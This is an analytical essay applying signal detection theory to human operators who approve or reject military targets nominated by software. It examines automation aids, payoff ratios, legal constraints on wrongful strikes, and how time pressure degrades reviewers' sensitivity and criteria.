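Face recognition closely parallels target nomination, since software searches a database and a person reviews the candidates it returns. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, pointed out that benchmark tests of the software leave out the reviewer's errors, so the results do not match accuracy in use. UNSW's *Combining the facial recognition decisions of humans and computers can prevent costly* (2018) reports that combining the responses of one examiner and the best algorithm then available gave perfect accuracy on a test, which neither achieved alone. However, combining two sets of responses differs from asking one person to review what the software has already selected.

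The correlation of 0.5 is invented, and a unit would have to estimate its own. The correlation should be lower when the operator has information that the software lacks, such as a radio intercept or a report that an enemy unit has surrendered. It may also be low for legal status if the software identifies objects without assessing whether an attack would be lawful.

### The software's cut-off and the whole system

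Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, showed that the cut-off at which an alarm system performs best alone is generally not the best one for the system and its operator together. A developer who tests targeting software without an operator will naturally choose the cut-off that is best for the software alone. Sorkin and Woods were writing about automated factories, flight decks and power plant control rooms, where a person checks the alarms from a system that monitors a process. They modelled the person and the alarm as two detectors that receive partly correlated, noisy information. Overall performance depended heavily on how the alarm's cut-off interacted with the person's way of monitoring, and sometimes the pair could reach only a narrow range of detection and error rates. Sorkin and Woods concluded that designers could gain a great deal by setting the cut-off with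 the operator's workload in mind.

In the invented example, if the software nominates 1% of non-targets instead of 5%, it finds 75% of targets instead of 91%. At a base rate of 1%, the queue from 100,000 objects shrinks from 5,860 nominations to 1,740, and prior validity rises from 16% to 43%. If the objects came in over one day, ten operators on duty would have 8.3 minutes for each nomination instead of 2.5. But the software would drop another 160 valid targets before anybody saw them. The remaining invalid nominations would also look more like targets, which would reduce the operator's separation from about 1.1 to a little under 1 if extra time did not help.

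Software can also withhold a verdict on uncertain cases. Swanson (2010), in *Response Criterion Placement Modulates the Effects of Graded Alerting Systems on Human*, compared aids that all had a d′ of 2 in a simulated medical search. Verdicts were right 84% of the time for an aid that always gave one, and 90%, 94% and 96% of the time for aids that withheld progressively more. All the aids improved people's detection. Those that withheld verdicts tended to help more, but this was only a trend.

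The operator's review can achieve less than a stricter machine cut-off would. In the example, when the machine's and operator's evidence have a correlation of 0.5, the two together approve 79% of all targets and 2.6% of all non-targets. The machine alone would keep 85% of targets if its cut-off were raised to pass the same 2.6% of non-targets. If the two sources of evidence were independent, the pair would approve 77% of targets and 0.8% of non-targets, while the machine alone would keep only 72% of targets at that error rate.

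The operator could choose a better cut-off than the one assumed here, but there is a ceiling. For two normally distributed sources with sensitivities d₁ and d₂ and a correlation of r, the highest sensitivity that any combination can reach is:

d′max = √[(d₁² + d₂² − 2r·d₁·d₂) / (1 − r²)]

With sensitivities of 2 for the operator and 3 for the machine, the combined sensitivity is 3.61 when r is 0, 3.06 when r is 0.5 and exactly 3 when r is two-thirds, where the operator's evidence adds nothing to the machine's. This result concerns only discrimination, and there may be legal or moral reasons to require human approval that do not depend on it. It suggests that giving the operator a different source of information could be worth more than giving them more time with the same picture.

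### The contingent criterion

Robinson and Sorkin's contingent criterion model, also from 1985, describes how a person should use a machine's yes or no. The person keeps two cut-offs, a lenient one for cases that the machine has flagged and a strict one for cases that it has not. *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions*, an online supplement to a later experiment, gives the formulas. When both kinds of error are equally serious, the best standard for a flagged case is:

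β₊ = (1 − p) / p and c₊ = ln β₊ / d′

The standard for an unflagged case, c₋, has the same form, with the probability that an unflagged object is a target in place of p. The rates for the pair are:

H(pair) = Hₘ × Φ(d′/2 − c₊) + (1 − Hₘ) × Φ(d′/2 − c₋)

F(pair) = Fₘ × Φ(−d′/2 − c₊) + (1 − Fₘ) × Φ(−d′/2 − c₋)

In each line, the term before the plus sign covers the objects the machine flagged, and the term after it covers the rest. A targeting operator never sees the rest, so the second term disappears and only c₊ matters. The pair's H therefore cannot exceed Hₘ, however good the operator is. The formulas assume that the operator's evidence is independent of the machine's. When it is not, substituting the operator's d′ on nominated objects gives an approximation.

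For an operator with a d′ of 2, the best c₊ is −1.47 when prior validity is 95% and +0.83 when it is 16%. The less the operator can discriminate, the further the best criterion lies from zero. With a d′ of 1.1 and a prior validity of 95%, c₊ is −2.68, and the operator should approve 98% of the invalid nominations. This assumes that a wrongful approval is no worse than a wrongful rejection. If wrongful approvals were worse, the operator should apply a stricter standard. Still, the example shows that a very high approval rate can be rational when the software is good and the operator's evidence is poor.

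Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, calculated how much a person and a yes/no aid can achieve together if their evidence is independent and the person uses the aid perfectly. A person and an aid that each have a d′ of 1 can reach about 1.3. If the aid's d′ is 2, the pair reaches about 2.06, so the person adds almost nothing. If it is 0.5, the pair reaches 1.08, and the aid adds almost nothing. Their approximation for other values is:

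d′(pair) = √(d′ₕ² + d′ₐ² − 0.3·d′ₕ·d′ₐ)

where d′ₕ belongs to the person and d′ₐ to the aid. It describes a person who also judges the unflagged cases, so it is optimistic for an operator who sees only nominations.

Meyer and Kuchar then varied how much weight the person gave to the aid. When the aid is much better than the person, giving it too little weight makes the pair perform worse than the aid would alone. A person who gives too much weight to a poor aid does worse than with no aid. In the experiments they reviewed, people gave too little weight to valid aids and kept responding to warnings unrelated to the true state of the system.

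### How efficiently people use an aid

O'Brien and Feldman asked whether people combine an adviser's verdict with their own evidence in *Signal Detection Theory and Methods for Evaluating Human Performance in Decision Tasks*, an undated paper on research for NASA. Participants used four gauges, with a combined d′ of about 1.3, to judge whether a system was malfunctioning. They also had an automated adviser, whose d′ ranged from 0.19 to 2.77. Performance rose at an increasing rate as the adviser improved, which ruled out the possibility that people used only the gauges or only the adviser. The results could not show whether people combined the two or followed whichever was better.

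*Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017) compared people with seven models of how someone might use an aid. In three experiments, with 40, 37 and 36 participants, people judged whether images of random dots contained more orange or more blue, in a true mix of 52% to 48%. Each person made 100 scored judgements alone and 100 with an aid that had a d′ of 3 and was right 93% of the time. They knew how accurate the aid was, had no time limit and learned after every judgement whether they were correct.

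The aid raised d′ by an average of 0.54, but d′ remained 0.69 below what the best contingent criterion would have produced. It was also 0.29 below what participants would have achieved by leaving every judgement to whichever was more sensitive, themselves or the aid, which for most was probably the aid. In two of the experiments the aid also showed how strong its evidence was, but participants did no better with this information. Points for correct answers made little difference either.

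The loss arose because participants shifted their criteria in the right direction but only about half as far as they should have. After a yes from the aid, their average criterion (c) was −0.54, when the best value was −1.19. After a no, it was 0.60, when the best value was 1.19. Tikhomirov, Bartlett and colleagues (2023) call this pattern a "sluggish" contingent cut-off.

In target approval, a c₊ that is too high means that the operator rejects too many nominations by this statistical standard. The result is therefore evidence against the claim that people generally drift towards approving whatever a machine proposes, but not strong evidence, because the averages may hide large differences between people. A rival model, in which each participant sometimes defers to the aid, fitted the data about equally well. In that model, individual rates of deference were spread almost evenly between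 never and always. Bartlett and McCarley thought such inconsistency implausible and preferred the sluggish cut-off. The rival model still gives an auditor reason to score operators individually, since a unit's average could look cautious while some members approved almost everything.

The aid's mistakes were also easier to catch in the experiments than a machine's mistakes would be for a targeting operator. The computer generated the aid's evidence separately from the dots, so when the aid was wrong, the image was no more misleading than usual. Participants therefore kept their full sensitivity when the aid was wrong, whereas an operator who shares the machine's evidence does not.

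People use reliable aids less efficiently than unreliable ones. Bartlett and McCarley (2020), in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, tested aids that were right 60%, 85% or 96% of the time. Only the two better aids improved performance, yet people came close to the best possible use of the 60% aid and fell well short with the others. They tended to give the aids little weight, which suited the least reliable one. Munoz Gomez Andrade, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Leaving money on the table*, also varied task difficulty in an experiment with 127 people. Performance fell furthest below the best possible level when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest.

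If higher request rates leave less time per nomination and this worsens the operator's own judgement, an operator facing high prior validity should rely more on the machine, at least while both errors count equally. At a prior validity of 95%, the best c₊ moves from −1.47 to −2.94 as d′ falls from 2 to 1. Some movement towards approval under time pressure could therefore be a sensible adjustment rather than a lapse. Munoz Gomez Andrade and colleagues' results suggest that people adjust too little, although their participants did not approve targets, and experiments on automation bias test the opposite failure, over-reliance on the machine, more directly.

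### Alternatives that never reach the operator

The sections above cover how well the operator judges a target once the machine has nominated it. In *The Triage Trap*, Talbert (2026), a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, argues that the analysis should start earlier, with software that filters out other targets and shows a commander only the best one. Talbert calls this the triage trap and distinguishes it from automation bias, in which the commander sees several options but gives the machine's choice too much weight. In the triage trap, the commander never sees the other options and can only approve or reject the one on the screen.

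Talbert's main example comes from a training exercise in which AI monitored a hotel's surveillance cameras. A role-player left by a side exit with his head lowered and in a simple disguise, and the software gave that camera's feed a low priority. An analyst found him only by rewinding the footage after another sensor suggested he had left. Talbert offers this as an illustration, not proof. He also accepts that the problem is older than AI, because human analysts have always filtered what reaches a commander. The example still supports a fair objection to an audit that scores only approvals and rejections, because the missed person would not appear in any of the four cells of the outcome table.

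Auditing the software as well as the operator can close part of the gap. The share of all targets that both stages approve is the software's hit rate, Hₘ, times the operator's hit rate on nominated targets, H. In the invented example, this is 0.91 × 0.87, or 79%. To estimate Hₘ, auditors have to examine objects that the software did not nominate. At a base rate of 1%, there are about 94,000 such objects and 90 of them are targets, so a random sample would contain roughly one target per thousand objects. Auditors could find more by sampling just below the software's cut-off, but they would then miss well-disguised targets with very low scores.

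Better sampling cannot answer the rest of the objection. A commander may need to know whether another target would serve the same purpose with less harm, or whether to strike at all. H and F describe separate yes/no decisions, and a correct approval counts the same whether or not a better option existed. Talbert proposes that military doctrine specify when software must present competing hypotheses, alternative targets or explicit uncertainty, even if this takes more time. Choosing among several targets would be a different task from approving one, and would need a different measure of performance.

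## Setting the approval standard from payoffs and prior validity

The formula for c₊ treated wrongful approvals and wrongful rejections as equally serious. Few people would accept that for target approval, where a wrongful approval can kill a civilian and a wrongful rejection may only delay an attack. Once someone has decided how much worse one error is than the other, signal detection theory gives the best criterion for any prior validity and sensitivity. Whether an approval rate is justified therefore depends partly on how the errors are weighed.

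### From payoffs to a criterion

The payoff ratio, R, is the loss from approving an invalid target instead of rejecting it, divided by the loss from rejecting a valid target instead of approving it. An R of 50 means one wrongful approval is as bad as 50 wrongful rejections.

Suppose that an operator has looked at the evidence and the probability that the target is valid is now q. If the loss from rejecting a valid target is one unit, rejection has an expected loss of q and approval has an expected loss of (1 − q)R. Approval is better when q is greater than (1 − q)R, or in other words when the odds of validity are greater than R:

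q / (1 − q) > R

The operator therefore needs to be more than 50% sure if R is 1, 90% sure if R is 9 and 98% sure if R is 50.

By Bayes's theorem, these odds equal the odds before the operator looked, p/(1 − p), multiplied by the likelihood ratio of the evidence. The operator should approve when the likelihood ratio exceeds:

β* = [(1 − p) / p] × R

The earlier relation ln β = c × d′ turns β* into a position on the evidence scale:

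c* = ln β* / d′

*Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory* (Locke and Robinson, 2021), a paper on mood and anxiety disorders, gives a general version of R with a separate value for each of the four outcomes. In the terms used here, the numerator is the value of a correct rejection minus the value of a wrongful approval, and the denominator is the value of a correct approval minus the value of a wrongful rejection. Operators' credit for correct decisions therefore affects R as much as their penalties for errors do.

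Meyer and Kuchar note that β* is also the slope of the ROC curve at the best point. If p is 0.9 and R is 50, β* is 5.6. An operator at that point who became slightly more lenient would approve another 5.6% of valid nominations for every extra 1% of invalid ones. In a queue of 900 valid and 100 invalid nominations, that is 50 more valid targets approved for each additional invalid one, the break-even ratio when R is 50.

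The prior odds are easy to invert by mistake. Scurich, John and Burns, in *Enhancing Aviation Security Through the Use of Signal Detection Theory*, use the same formula to select low-risk airline passengers for quicker screening. They write that β* is 1 if wrongly giving a passenger quick screening is three times as bad as wrongly withholding it and if 25% of passengers are low-risk. Their formula gives 9 for that case, and would give 1 if 75% were low-risk. The same mistake in a targeting unit where p is 0.9 and R is 9 would produce a β* of 81 instead of 1, and operators would reject almost every nomination.

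### When nine nominations in ten are valid

The table applies the formulas to an invented queue of 900 valid and 100 invalid nominations.

| R | Certainty needed | d′ | c* | H | F | Valid approved | Invalid approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2 | −1.10 | 0.98 | 0.54 | 884 | 54 |
| 1 | 50% | 1 | −2.20 | 0.997 | 0.955 | 897 | 96 |
| 9 | 90% | 2 | 0 | 0.84 | 0.16 | 757 | 16 |
| 9 | 90% | 1 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 622 | 31 |
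| 50 | 98% | 2 | 0.86 | 0.56 | 0.03 | 501 | 3 |
| 50 | 98% | 1 | 1.71 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 101 | 1 |

In the second row, the best policy approves 99.7% of valid nominations and 95.5% of invalid ones. An operator who follows it has accepted an R of 1 and reasoned perfectly, though an observer might suspect approval by default. The review achieves almost nothing, because approving everything unread would produce a loss of 100 units and this operator's decisions produce a loss of 99. If that result is unacceptable, the problem is either the value of R or an arrangement that gives the operator such weak evidence, and training the operator to resist bias would not correct either.

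When R is 50, the same operator should approve only about one nomination in ten and would reject almost 800 valid targets. A commander might reasonably conclude that the unit needs better evidence or fewer nominations before a new criterion.

### How falling sensitivity moves the best criterion

Shorter review times can reduce d′, as discussed in the next section. β* does not depend on d′, so the operator should still require the same degree of certainty. But c* equals ln β* divided by d′, so a nonzero c* moves further from zero as d′ falls. c* is negative if R is below the odds of validity, p/(1 − p), positive if R is above them, and zero at any d′ if R equals them.

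A drift towards approval under load is therefore defensible only if R is below the odds of validity. Those odds are 1 at a prior validity of 0.5, 9 at 0.9 and 19 at 0.95. In the earlier queue with a prior validity of 16%, a wrongful approval would have to be less than a fifth as bad as a wrongful rejection. Commanders and lawyers do not have to agree on an exact R to use this test. If prior validity is 0.9, and one of them favours an R of 20 and the other 200, both should expect operators to approve less as they become less able to tell valid from invalid targets.

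The dividing line also moves during a campaign. In the earlier example, prior validity fell from 67% to 27%, which lowered the odds of validity from about 2 to 0.37. At the same R, the operator would then need evidence more than five times as strong to justify an approval.

An auditor can run the formulas backwards to find the payoff ratio that would make an operator's behaviour optimal:

implied R = e^(c × d′) × p / (1 − p)

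At a prior validity of 0.9, Operator A, with a d′ of 2 and a c of 0, has an implied R of 9, and Operator B, with a d′ of 1 and a c of −1, has an implied R of 3.3. The implied R can also reveal a change that c alone does not. Suppose an operator uses the best criterion for an R of 50, which is 0.86 at a d′ of 2. Under load, d′ falls to 1 while c stays at 0.86. F nearly triples, from 0.03 to 0.09, and the implied R falls to 21, which means the operator now approves targets on weaker evidence.

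For this reason Locke and Robinson suggest comparing people by ln β when their sensitivities differ. Stanislaw and Todorov's preferred measure, c, still makes sense for describing where the cut-off lies, and an audit can report both. But an audit should not treat the implied R as evidence of what an operator values, because the operator may have misjudged p or approved some nominations without reading them.

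### Who sets the payoff ratio

In a laboratory, the experimenter announces the payoffs. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) applies the formula to an autonomous weapon working with a person, and also takes the ratio of costs and benefits as an input. Armed forces have to establish that ratio. Scurich and his co-authors call the acceptable trade-off between errors an inherently subjective value judgement, and warn that the current aviation security process contains implicit assumptions about that trade-off that some of the people affected might reject.

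Neither the US nor the Israeli military appears to have published a value of R for target approval. If commanders do not set R, each operator has to choose one, and may give more weight to personal consequences than to the harm done. McClelland describes how intelligence analysts who worked on terrorism learned that avoiding blame for a missed attack mattered far more than avoiding false alarms, while those who warned about weapons of mass destruction learned the opposite after the failure over Iraq. An operator who expects an inquiry after a missed launcher, but none after a strike on the wrong lorry, has a reason to act on a lower R than the commander intends.

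The numerator includes deaths and injuries from a wrongful approval, both to the person misidentified and to anyone nearby. It might also include the wasted weapon and the effect on the population's support. The denominator includes the harm a valid target would do if it survived, such as a launcher firing on friendly troops. Expected harm to bystanders from striking a valid target reduces the gain from a correct approval, which makes the denominator smaller and R larger. If that harm outweighs the military gain, no amount of evidence about the target's identity justifies approval.

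Whether a rejected target can be reconsidered matters as much as the value placed on either error. Suppose the loss from a wrongful approval is 100 units and the loss from permanently missing a valid target is 10, so R is 10. If the unit later finds and strikes four in five of the valid targets it wrongly rejects, and the delay does no harm, the average loss from a wrongful rejection falls to 2 and R rises to 50. For an operator with a d′ of 2 and a prior validity of 0.9, the best c then rises from 0.05 to 0.86, and F falls from 0.15 to 0.03.

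Invalid targets can also return, which weakens this argument for caution. If software nominated the same invalid object five times and each review were independent, an F of 0.03 would give the object about a 14% chance of being approved at least once. The true figure would probably be lower, because the object would look much the same each time and the reviews would not be independent. A unit that relies on targets being nominated again should still count errors per object as well as per nomination.

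R will also differ between nominations. A launcher in open desert may threaten many soldiers and have no bystanders nearby, while a man in an apartment block may pose no immediate threat. A single R would be too strict for one or too lenient for the other, so a unit should set R by class of target and score each class separately.

### Whether lives may enter such a ratio

Many people would object to calculating a standard this way, because they hold that a civilian has a claim not to be attacked that no number of destroyed launchers cancels. The formula adds up losses without regard to who suffers them, and treats killing someone as the same kind of loss as failing to prevent a death. An explicit R could also make a bad standard look scientific, since a commander who wanted more approvals could simply lower it.

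Defenders of the method can correctly point out that any unit that approves targets on less than certain evidence is, in effect, already trading one kind of error against another, and the formula for implied R gives that tradeoff. But the calculation does more to reveal the unit's standard than to justify it, because a pattern of decisions can have an implied R even if no one was entitled to choose that R by weighing civilian deaths against military gains.

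Philosophers of science have a similar dispute over whether moral values should affect how much evidence a scientist demands before accepting a claim. Kaivanto and Steel (2019) use signal detection theory to ask how far such values should move the threshold, and conclude that the answer requires information about base rates. In targeting, an instruction to "be careful" therefore cannot determine the approval criterion without information about what share of nominations are valid.

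International law constrains the choice. The main treaty is Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977). The United States and Israel are not parties to it, but customary law binds them. Under Article 50, a person whose civilian status is in doubt counts as a civilian. The article gives no probability, and it cannot mean that any doubt rules out an attack, because some doubt nearly always remains. But the rule is hard to reconcile with an R of 1, under which an operator would approve an attack on someone who was 51% likely to be a fighter.

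It is less clear whether the operator may count prior validity towards removing the doubt. At an R of 1 and a p of 0.9, the operator should approve a target even when the evidence on the screen points somewhat against it, because the software is usually right. One view is that this is legitimate, since the software nominated this particular person for a reason. Another is that a good record with other nominations is not evidence about this one, so the operator should have separate grounds. A unit that took the second view could require the operator's own evidence to favour validity, by setting c to at least 0, and apply c* only where it is stricter. At a d′ of 1, that rule would reduce wrongful approvals from 96 to 31 among the 100 invalid nominations in the queue, but would increase rejections of valid targets from 3 to 278.

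Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian. The formula allows only approval or rejection on the evidence on the screen, but an operator can often ask for more evidence. The duty of precaution therefore comes first, and R applies to the doubt that remains after feasible checks. A commander who sends an operator 180 nominations an hour affects what that operator can feasibly check, so the resulting low d′ is partly the commander's choice.

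### Capping the wrongful approval rate

A unit that does not want to put a price on civilian lives can instead set a maximum for F and approve as many valid targets as that limit allows. Statisticians know this as the Neyman–Pearson rule, after Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson. They showed that a cut-off on the likelihood ratio gives the highest H for any chosen F. In the equal-variance model:

H = Φ[d′ + z(F)]

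Under a cap of 0.05, when d′ falls from 2 to 1, H falls from 0.64 to 0.26 and the criterion rises from 0.64 to 1.14. Under a cap, the criterion has to rise as sensitivity falls, whatever R and p are, so a drift towards approval under load is never defensible. Overloading operators also means losing valid targets, which commanders are likely to notice sooner than wrongful approvals.

Strict caps on wrong selections cause many misses when discrimination is ordinary. Scurich and colleagues calculated the share of low-risk passengers who would miss quicker screening under two limits on wrongly selected passengers. With a d′ of 2, about 23% would miss it at a limit of 10%, and 62% at a limit of 1%. With a d′ of 1, the shares would be about 60% and 90%. They list d′ values between 1 and 2 as typical for common diagnostic tests and rarely found reports of 3 or more, so a unit should not plan on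 operators good enough to meet a 1% cap with few misses.

Scurich and colleagues say that a fixed error rate avoids explicit consideration of the relative costs, but it still implies them. At a prior validity of 0.9 and a d′ of 2, a 5% cap on the share of invalid nominations approved implies an R of 33. In the queue with a prior validity of 16%, the same cap implies an R of 0.67, which means treating killing the wrong person as less serious than sparing the right one. The cap would let through 248 of that queue's 4,950 invalid nominations, and about 30% of approved targets would be invalid.

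The cap limits the risk to each person or object that the software wrongly nominates. This fits the view that every civilian has an individual claim to protection, but it does not limit the total harm. At 5,000 nominations a day and a prior validity of 0.9, operators operating at a 5% cap would wrongly approve 25 targets a day, or 50 if the volume doubled. A unit might therefore combine a cap on F with a limit on the expected number of wrongful approvals, and apply c* whenever it is stricter than both.

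### Why people fall short of the best criterion

Setting a standard does not ensure that operators will follow it. In their 1966 book, Green and Swets observed that people avoid extreme criteria, setting β too low when the best value is high and too high when it is low. Researchers call this conservatism or "sluggish beta", and have found it in many experiments since.

People respond especially weakly to payoffs. Zheng, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Type-1 and type-2 decisions feature computational noise of similar magnitude*, showed 319 people two squares for 0.3 seconds and asked which contained more dots. Some trials included a cue that one side was three times as likely to be correct, and others a cue that a correct answer on one side was worth three points instead of one. The ideal shift was the same for both cues. When the cue appeared first and favoured the left, the median criterion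 was 0.58 for the probability cue (best value 0.76) but only 0.19 for the reward cue (best value 0.69).

The first shortfall holds only relative to the cue. The favoured side was correct on 66% of trials, not the 75% that the cue implied, so participants moved their criterion too little for what they had been told but slightly too far for the true frequency. The larger shortfall, for rewards, is unaffected. Locke and Robinson's reanalysis of an experiment on telling high tones from low ones also shows a shortfall for rewards. Correct answers to the high tone earned four times as much, which made the best criterion −0.4. Healthy volunteers averaged −0.13, and people with symptoms of anxiety or low mood averaged 0.05, slightly on the wrong side of neutral.

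For target approval, the difference between how far operators adjust for payoffs and for probabilities could matter a great deal. At a p of 0.9 and an R of 50, prior validity favours approval, but the payoffs favour rejection more strongly, so ln β* is −2.2 + 3.9, or 1.7. Suppose an operator made 76% of the adjustment for prior validity and 28% of the adjustment for payoffs, as in the cue-first results. The total would then be −0.57. With a d′ of 2, the criterion would be −0.29 instead of 0.86, and F would be 0.24 instead of 0.03. Nobody has tested whether these proportions hold for such large ratios or for decisions about lives, but the example shows how an operator who knew the right values could still lean towards approval.

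The direction of the error therefore depends on R. Bartlett and McCarley's participants also had sluggish criteria and rejected too many flagged cases, but their task weighted both errors equally. If R is above the odds of validity, a criterion that stays too close to zero produces too many approvals.

Kantner, Vettel and Miller (2015), in *Dubious decision evidence and criterion flexibility in recognition memory*, tested something closer to an approval decision. They asked students to memorise computer-generated "suspicious" people and then pick them out on a simulated patrol. In some blocks, anyone identified as suspicious would face pursuit, probable injury and capture, and the instructions stressed that students must not misidentify the innocent. The figures looked so alike that students could barely tell them apart (d′ averaged 0.13). A student who followed the instructions should therefore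 have identified almost nobody, but those who received no feedback misidentified 39% of the innocent people.

In a second experiment, financial penalties for false alarms did not make students cautious enough. They earned 10 cents for each correct answer and, in some blocks, lost 20 cents for each false alarm but nothing for a miss. R was therefore 3 in those blocks, and with half the people familiar and a d′ of about 0.15, the best c was above 7. The average c was 0.43 without feedback and between 0.7 and 1 with it. Students still made false alarms on about a third of unfamiliar people without feedback and about a fifth with it. Kantner and colleagues conclude that people keep relying on their own evidence even when it is obviously almost worthless. The students' errors harmed no one, so the error rates may not carry over to military operators. But the result weakens the assumption that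 operators who can no longer tell targets from non-targets will fall back on the rule to reject when in doubt.

Another explanation is that people gain little from finding the exact optimum. Winterfeldt and Edwards (1973), in *Costs and Payoffs in Perceptual Research*, argued that expected value changes little over a wide range of cut-offs, which makes payoffs a weak form of instruction. At a p of 0.9, an R of 50 and a d′ of 2, lowering c from the optimum of 0.86 to 0.5 raises the total expected loss by only 10%. Wrongful approvals per 100 invalid nominations more than double, from 3 to 7, but extra correct approvals offset most of that loss. The total loss rises steeply further from the optimum, and at a c of 0 it is 68% above the minimum. A unit that monitors only total loss could miss the shift from 0.86 to 0.5, even though it matters greatly to the people wrongly attacked.

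Feedback can help, but it can also teach the wrong standard. In Kantner and colleagues' first experiment, students on some patrols were told not to miss anyone suspicious, although only 30% of the people they saw were suspicious. Feedback increased misses on those patrols by about ten percentage points, apparently because students learned that most people were innocent and tried to be right as often as possible. The effect reversed in the second experiment, where half the people were suspicious. If nine nominations in ten are valid, telling operators how often they were right would similarly push them towards approval. Feedback should therefore weight each error by R.

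Stating the standard as a degree of certainty, such as 98% for an R of 50, may also help because that figure stays the same when p or d′ changes. *Prior information differentially affects discrimination decisions and subjective confidence reports* found that people underused prior probabilities in their decisions but gave them more weight when they reported confidence. Operators might therefore take better account of prior validity if they rated their confidence before approving. A unit would first have to check that nominations rated 98% certain are valid 98% of the time.

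## How shorter review time changes sensitivity and criterion

The best criterion depends on sensitivity, and sensitivity depends on how long the operator can look at each nomination. An operator has at most 60 seconds per nomination at 60 requests an hour, and at most 20 seconds at 180. A hurried operator may discriminate less well, demand less evidence, or stop reading some nominations. Any of these can raise the number of wrongful approvals, but they affect the hit rate (H) and false-alarm rate (F) differently.

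### How sensitivity grows with time

Faster decisions are generally less accurate, and Heitz (2014), in *The speed-accuracy tradeoff*, reviews evidence of this in animals from insects to primates. *On the temporal dynamics of spatial stimulus-response transfer*, a study of simple reaction tasks, gives a widely used formula for the relationship and credits it to the psychologist Wickelgren:

d′(t) = λ(1 − e^(−γ(t − δ))) when t is greater than δ, and 0 otherwise

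Here t is the review time. *The structure-sensitivity of memory access* fits the same curve to judgements about sentences and explains its three parameters. The intercept, δ, is the initial period in which people do no better than chance. The rate, γ, is how quickly sensitivity grows after that, and the asymptote, λ, is the level at which it stops growing. (Psychologists often write the rate as β, but here β already stands for the likelihood ratio.) *Hierarchical structure and memory mechanisms in agreement attraction* compares processing speeds using δ + 1/γ, the time at which sensitivity reaches about 63% of the asymptote.

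For a targeting operator, δ would include the time needed to open the imagery and find the nominated object. λ would depend on the operator's skill and on what the display contains, so extra time cannot raise it.

Researchers usually measure the curve with the response-signal method. Participants see a stimulus, wait for a tone, and then must answer within about 300 milliseconds. Researchers vary the delay before the tone to control decision time, and calculate d′ at each delay. A unit could do something similar by closing the image after a set number of seconds. It should check that the formula fits its own data, since most of the experiments supporting the formula involve decisions that take at most a few seconds.

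The table uses the invented values λ = 2.5, γ = 0.05 per second and δ = 5 seconds, and assumes the operator spends the whole interval between requests on the review. The last two columns also assume a prior validity of 0.9 and a payoff ratio of 50, as in the earlier example.

| Requests per hour | Review time | d′ | Invalid nominations approved at c = 0 | Best c | Valid targets approved per hour at the best c |
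|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 180 s | 2.50 | 11% | 0.69 | 13 |
| 60 | 60 s | 2.34 | 12% | 0.73 | 36 |
| 104 | 35 s | 1.93 | 17% | 0.89 | 50 |
| 180 | 20 s | 1.32 | 25% | 1.30 | 42 |
| 360 | 10 s | 0.55 | 39% | 3.10 | 1 |

Cutting the review from three minutes to one barely lowers d′, but cutting it from 60 seconds to 20 lowers d′ by one point. A unit that tested its operators only at 20 and 60 requests an hour would see little difference and might wrongly conclude that they could handle 180. At 360 an hour, operators have ten seconds for each review and learn nothing useful in the first five.

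The last column shows that more requests do not always yield more approved targets. An operator who holds to the standard must become stricter as d′ falls. Between 104 and 180 requests an hour, the stricter criterion loses more valid targets than the extra nominations add. An operator who kept the criterion that was best at 60 requests an hour would approve more targets at 180, but would also approve about 1.5 invalid ones an hour instead of 0.45.

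### Evidence accumulation

The speed–accuracy function describes how sensitivity changes, and drift diffusion models add an account of how the operator decides. They assume the operator gathers evidence bit by bit and keeps a running total, which on average rises for a valid target and falls for an invalid one. Each piece of evidence is noisy, so the total sometimes moves in the wrong direction.

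Srivastava, Surana and colleagues (2013), in *Mixed Human-Robot Team Surveillance*, use a version with a deadline to model an operator who checks evidence collected by drones. Let x₀ be the starting total, μ the average change per second and σ the amount of noise. At the deadline, T, the total has a normal distribution with a mean of x₀ + μT for a valid target or x₀ − μT for an invalid one, and a standard deviation of σ√T. If the operator approves whenever the total is above 0, it follows that:

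d′ = 2μ√T / σ and c = −x₀ / (σ√T)

Cutting the time to a quarter therefore halves d′ and doubles the distance of c from zero, even though the operator began each review with the same leaning. This version puts no ceiling on d′, unlike the speed–accuracy function, so it may suit a live video feed better than a single photograph.

Srivastava and colleagues set the starting total according to the prior odds, at x₀ = σ² ln[p/(1 − p)] / 2μ. Substituting this into the formula for c gives −ln[p/(1 − p)] / d′, which is the best criterion when both errors count equally. At a prior validity of 0.9, c falls from −1.10 to −2.20 when d′ falls from 2 to 1, as in the earlier table. This happens because the operator has less time to gather evidence against a nomination, even though the operator trusts the software no more than before. A falling c under time pressure is thus weak evidence that an operator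 has lowered the standard of proof, which is another reason to report ln β as well.

Without a fixed deadline, the operator stops when the total reaches one of two boundaries, an upper one for approval or a lower one for rejection. *Fast and slow errors* describes the common view that people under time pressure decide with less certainty. The model represents this by moving both boundaries closer to the starting point. A belief that most nominations are valid instead moves the starting point closer to the approval boundary. The table compares these changes for an invented operator who begins with a d′ of 2 and a c of 0.

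| | Average time on valid nominations | Average time on invalid nominations | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original operator | 100% | 100% | 0.84 | 0.16 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Both boundaries half as far away | 29% | 29% | 0.70 | 0.30 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Starting point halfway to approval | 59% | 99% | 0.95 | 0.41 | 1.9 | −0.7 |

Moving the decision boundaries closer together lowers measured sensitivity and barely changes the criterion, even though the operator sees the evidence as clearly as before and only stops sooner. Moving the starting point toward approval mainly lowers the criterion. Closer boundaries speed up approvals and rejections equally, whereas a shifted starting point makes approvals faster than rejections, and nearly all the time saved is on valid nominations.

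Actual time pressure may do more than move the boundaries. *The samplr package*, which describes software for modelling judgement, reports an analysis in which the tradeoff between speed and accuracy came mainly from the distance between the boundaries. The speed of evidence gathering and the time spent on steps other than the decision, such as pressing the key, contributed less. A rushed operator may therefore also take in poorer evidence each second.

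### When requests outrun reviews

An operator with a queue has to consider the waiting nominations as well as the one on the screen. The load on the operator is the request rate multiplied by the review time. At 60 requests an hour and 45 seconds per review, the load is 60 × 45/3,600, or 0.75. At 80 requests an hour, the load is 1 and the operator has no spare time.

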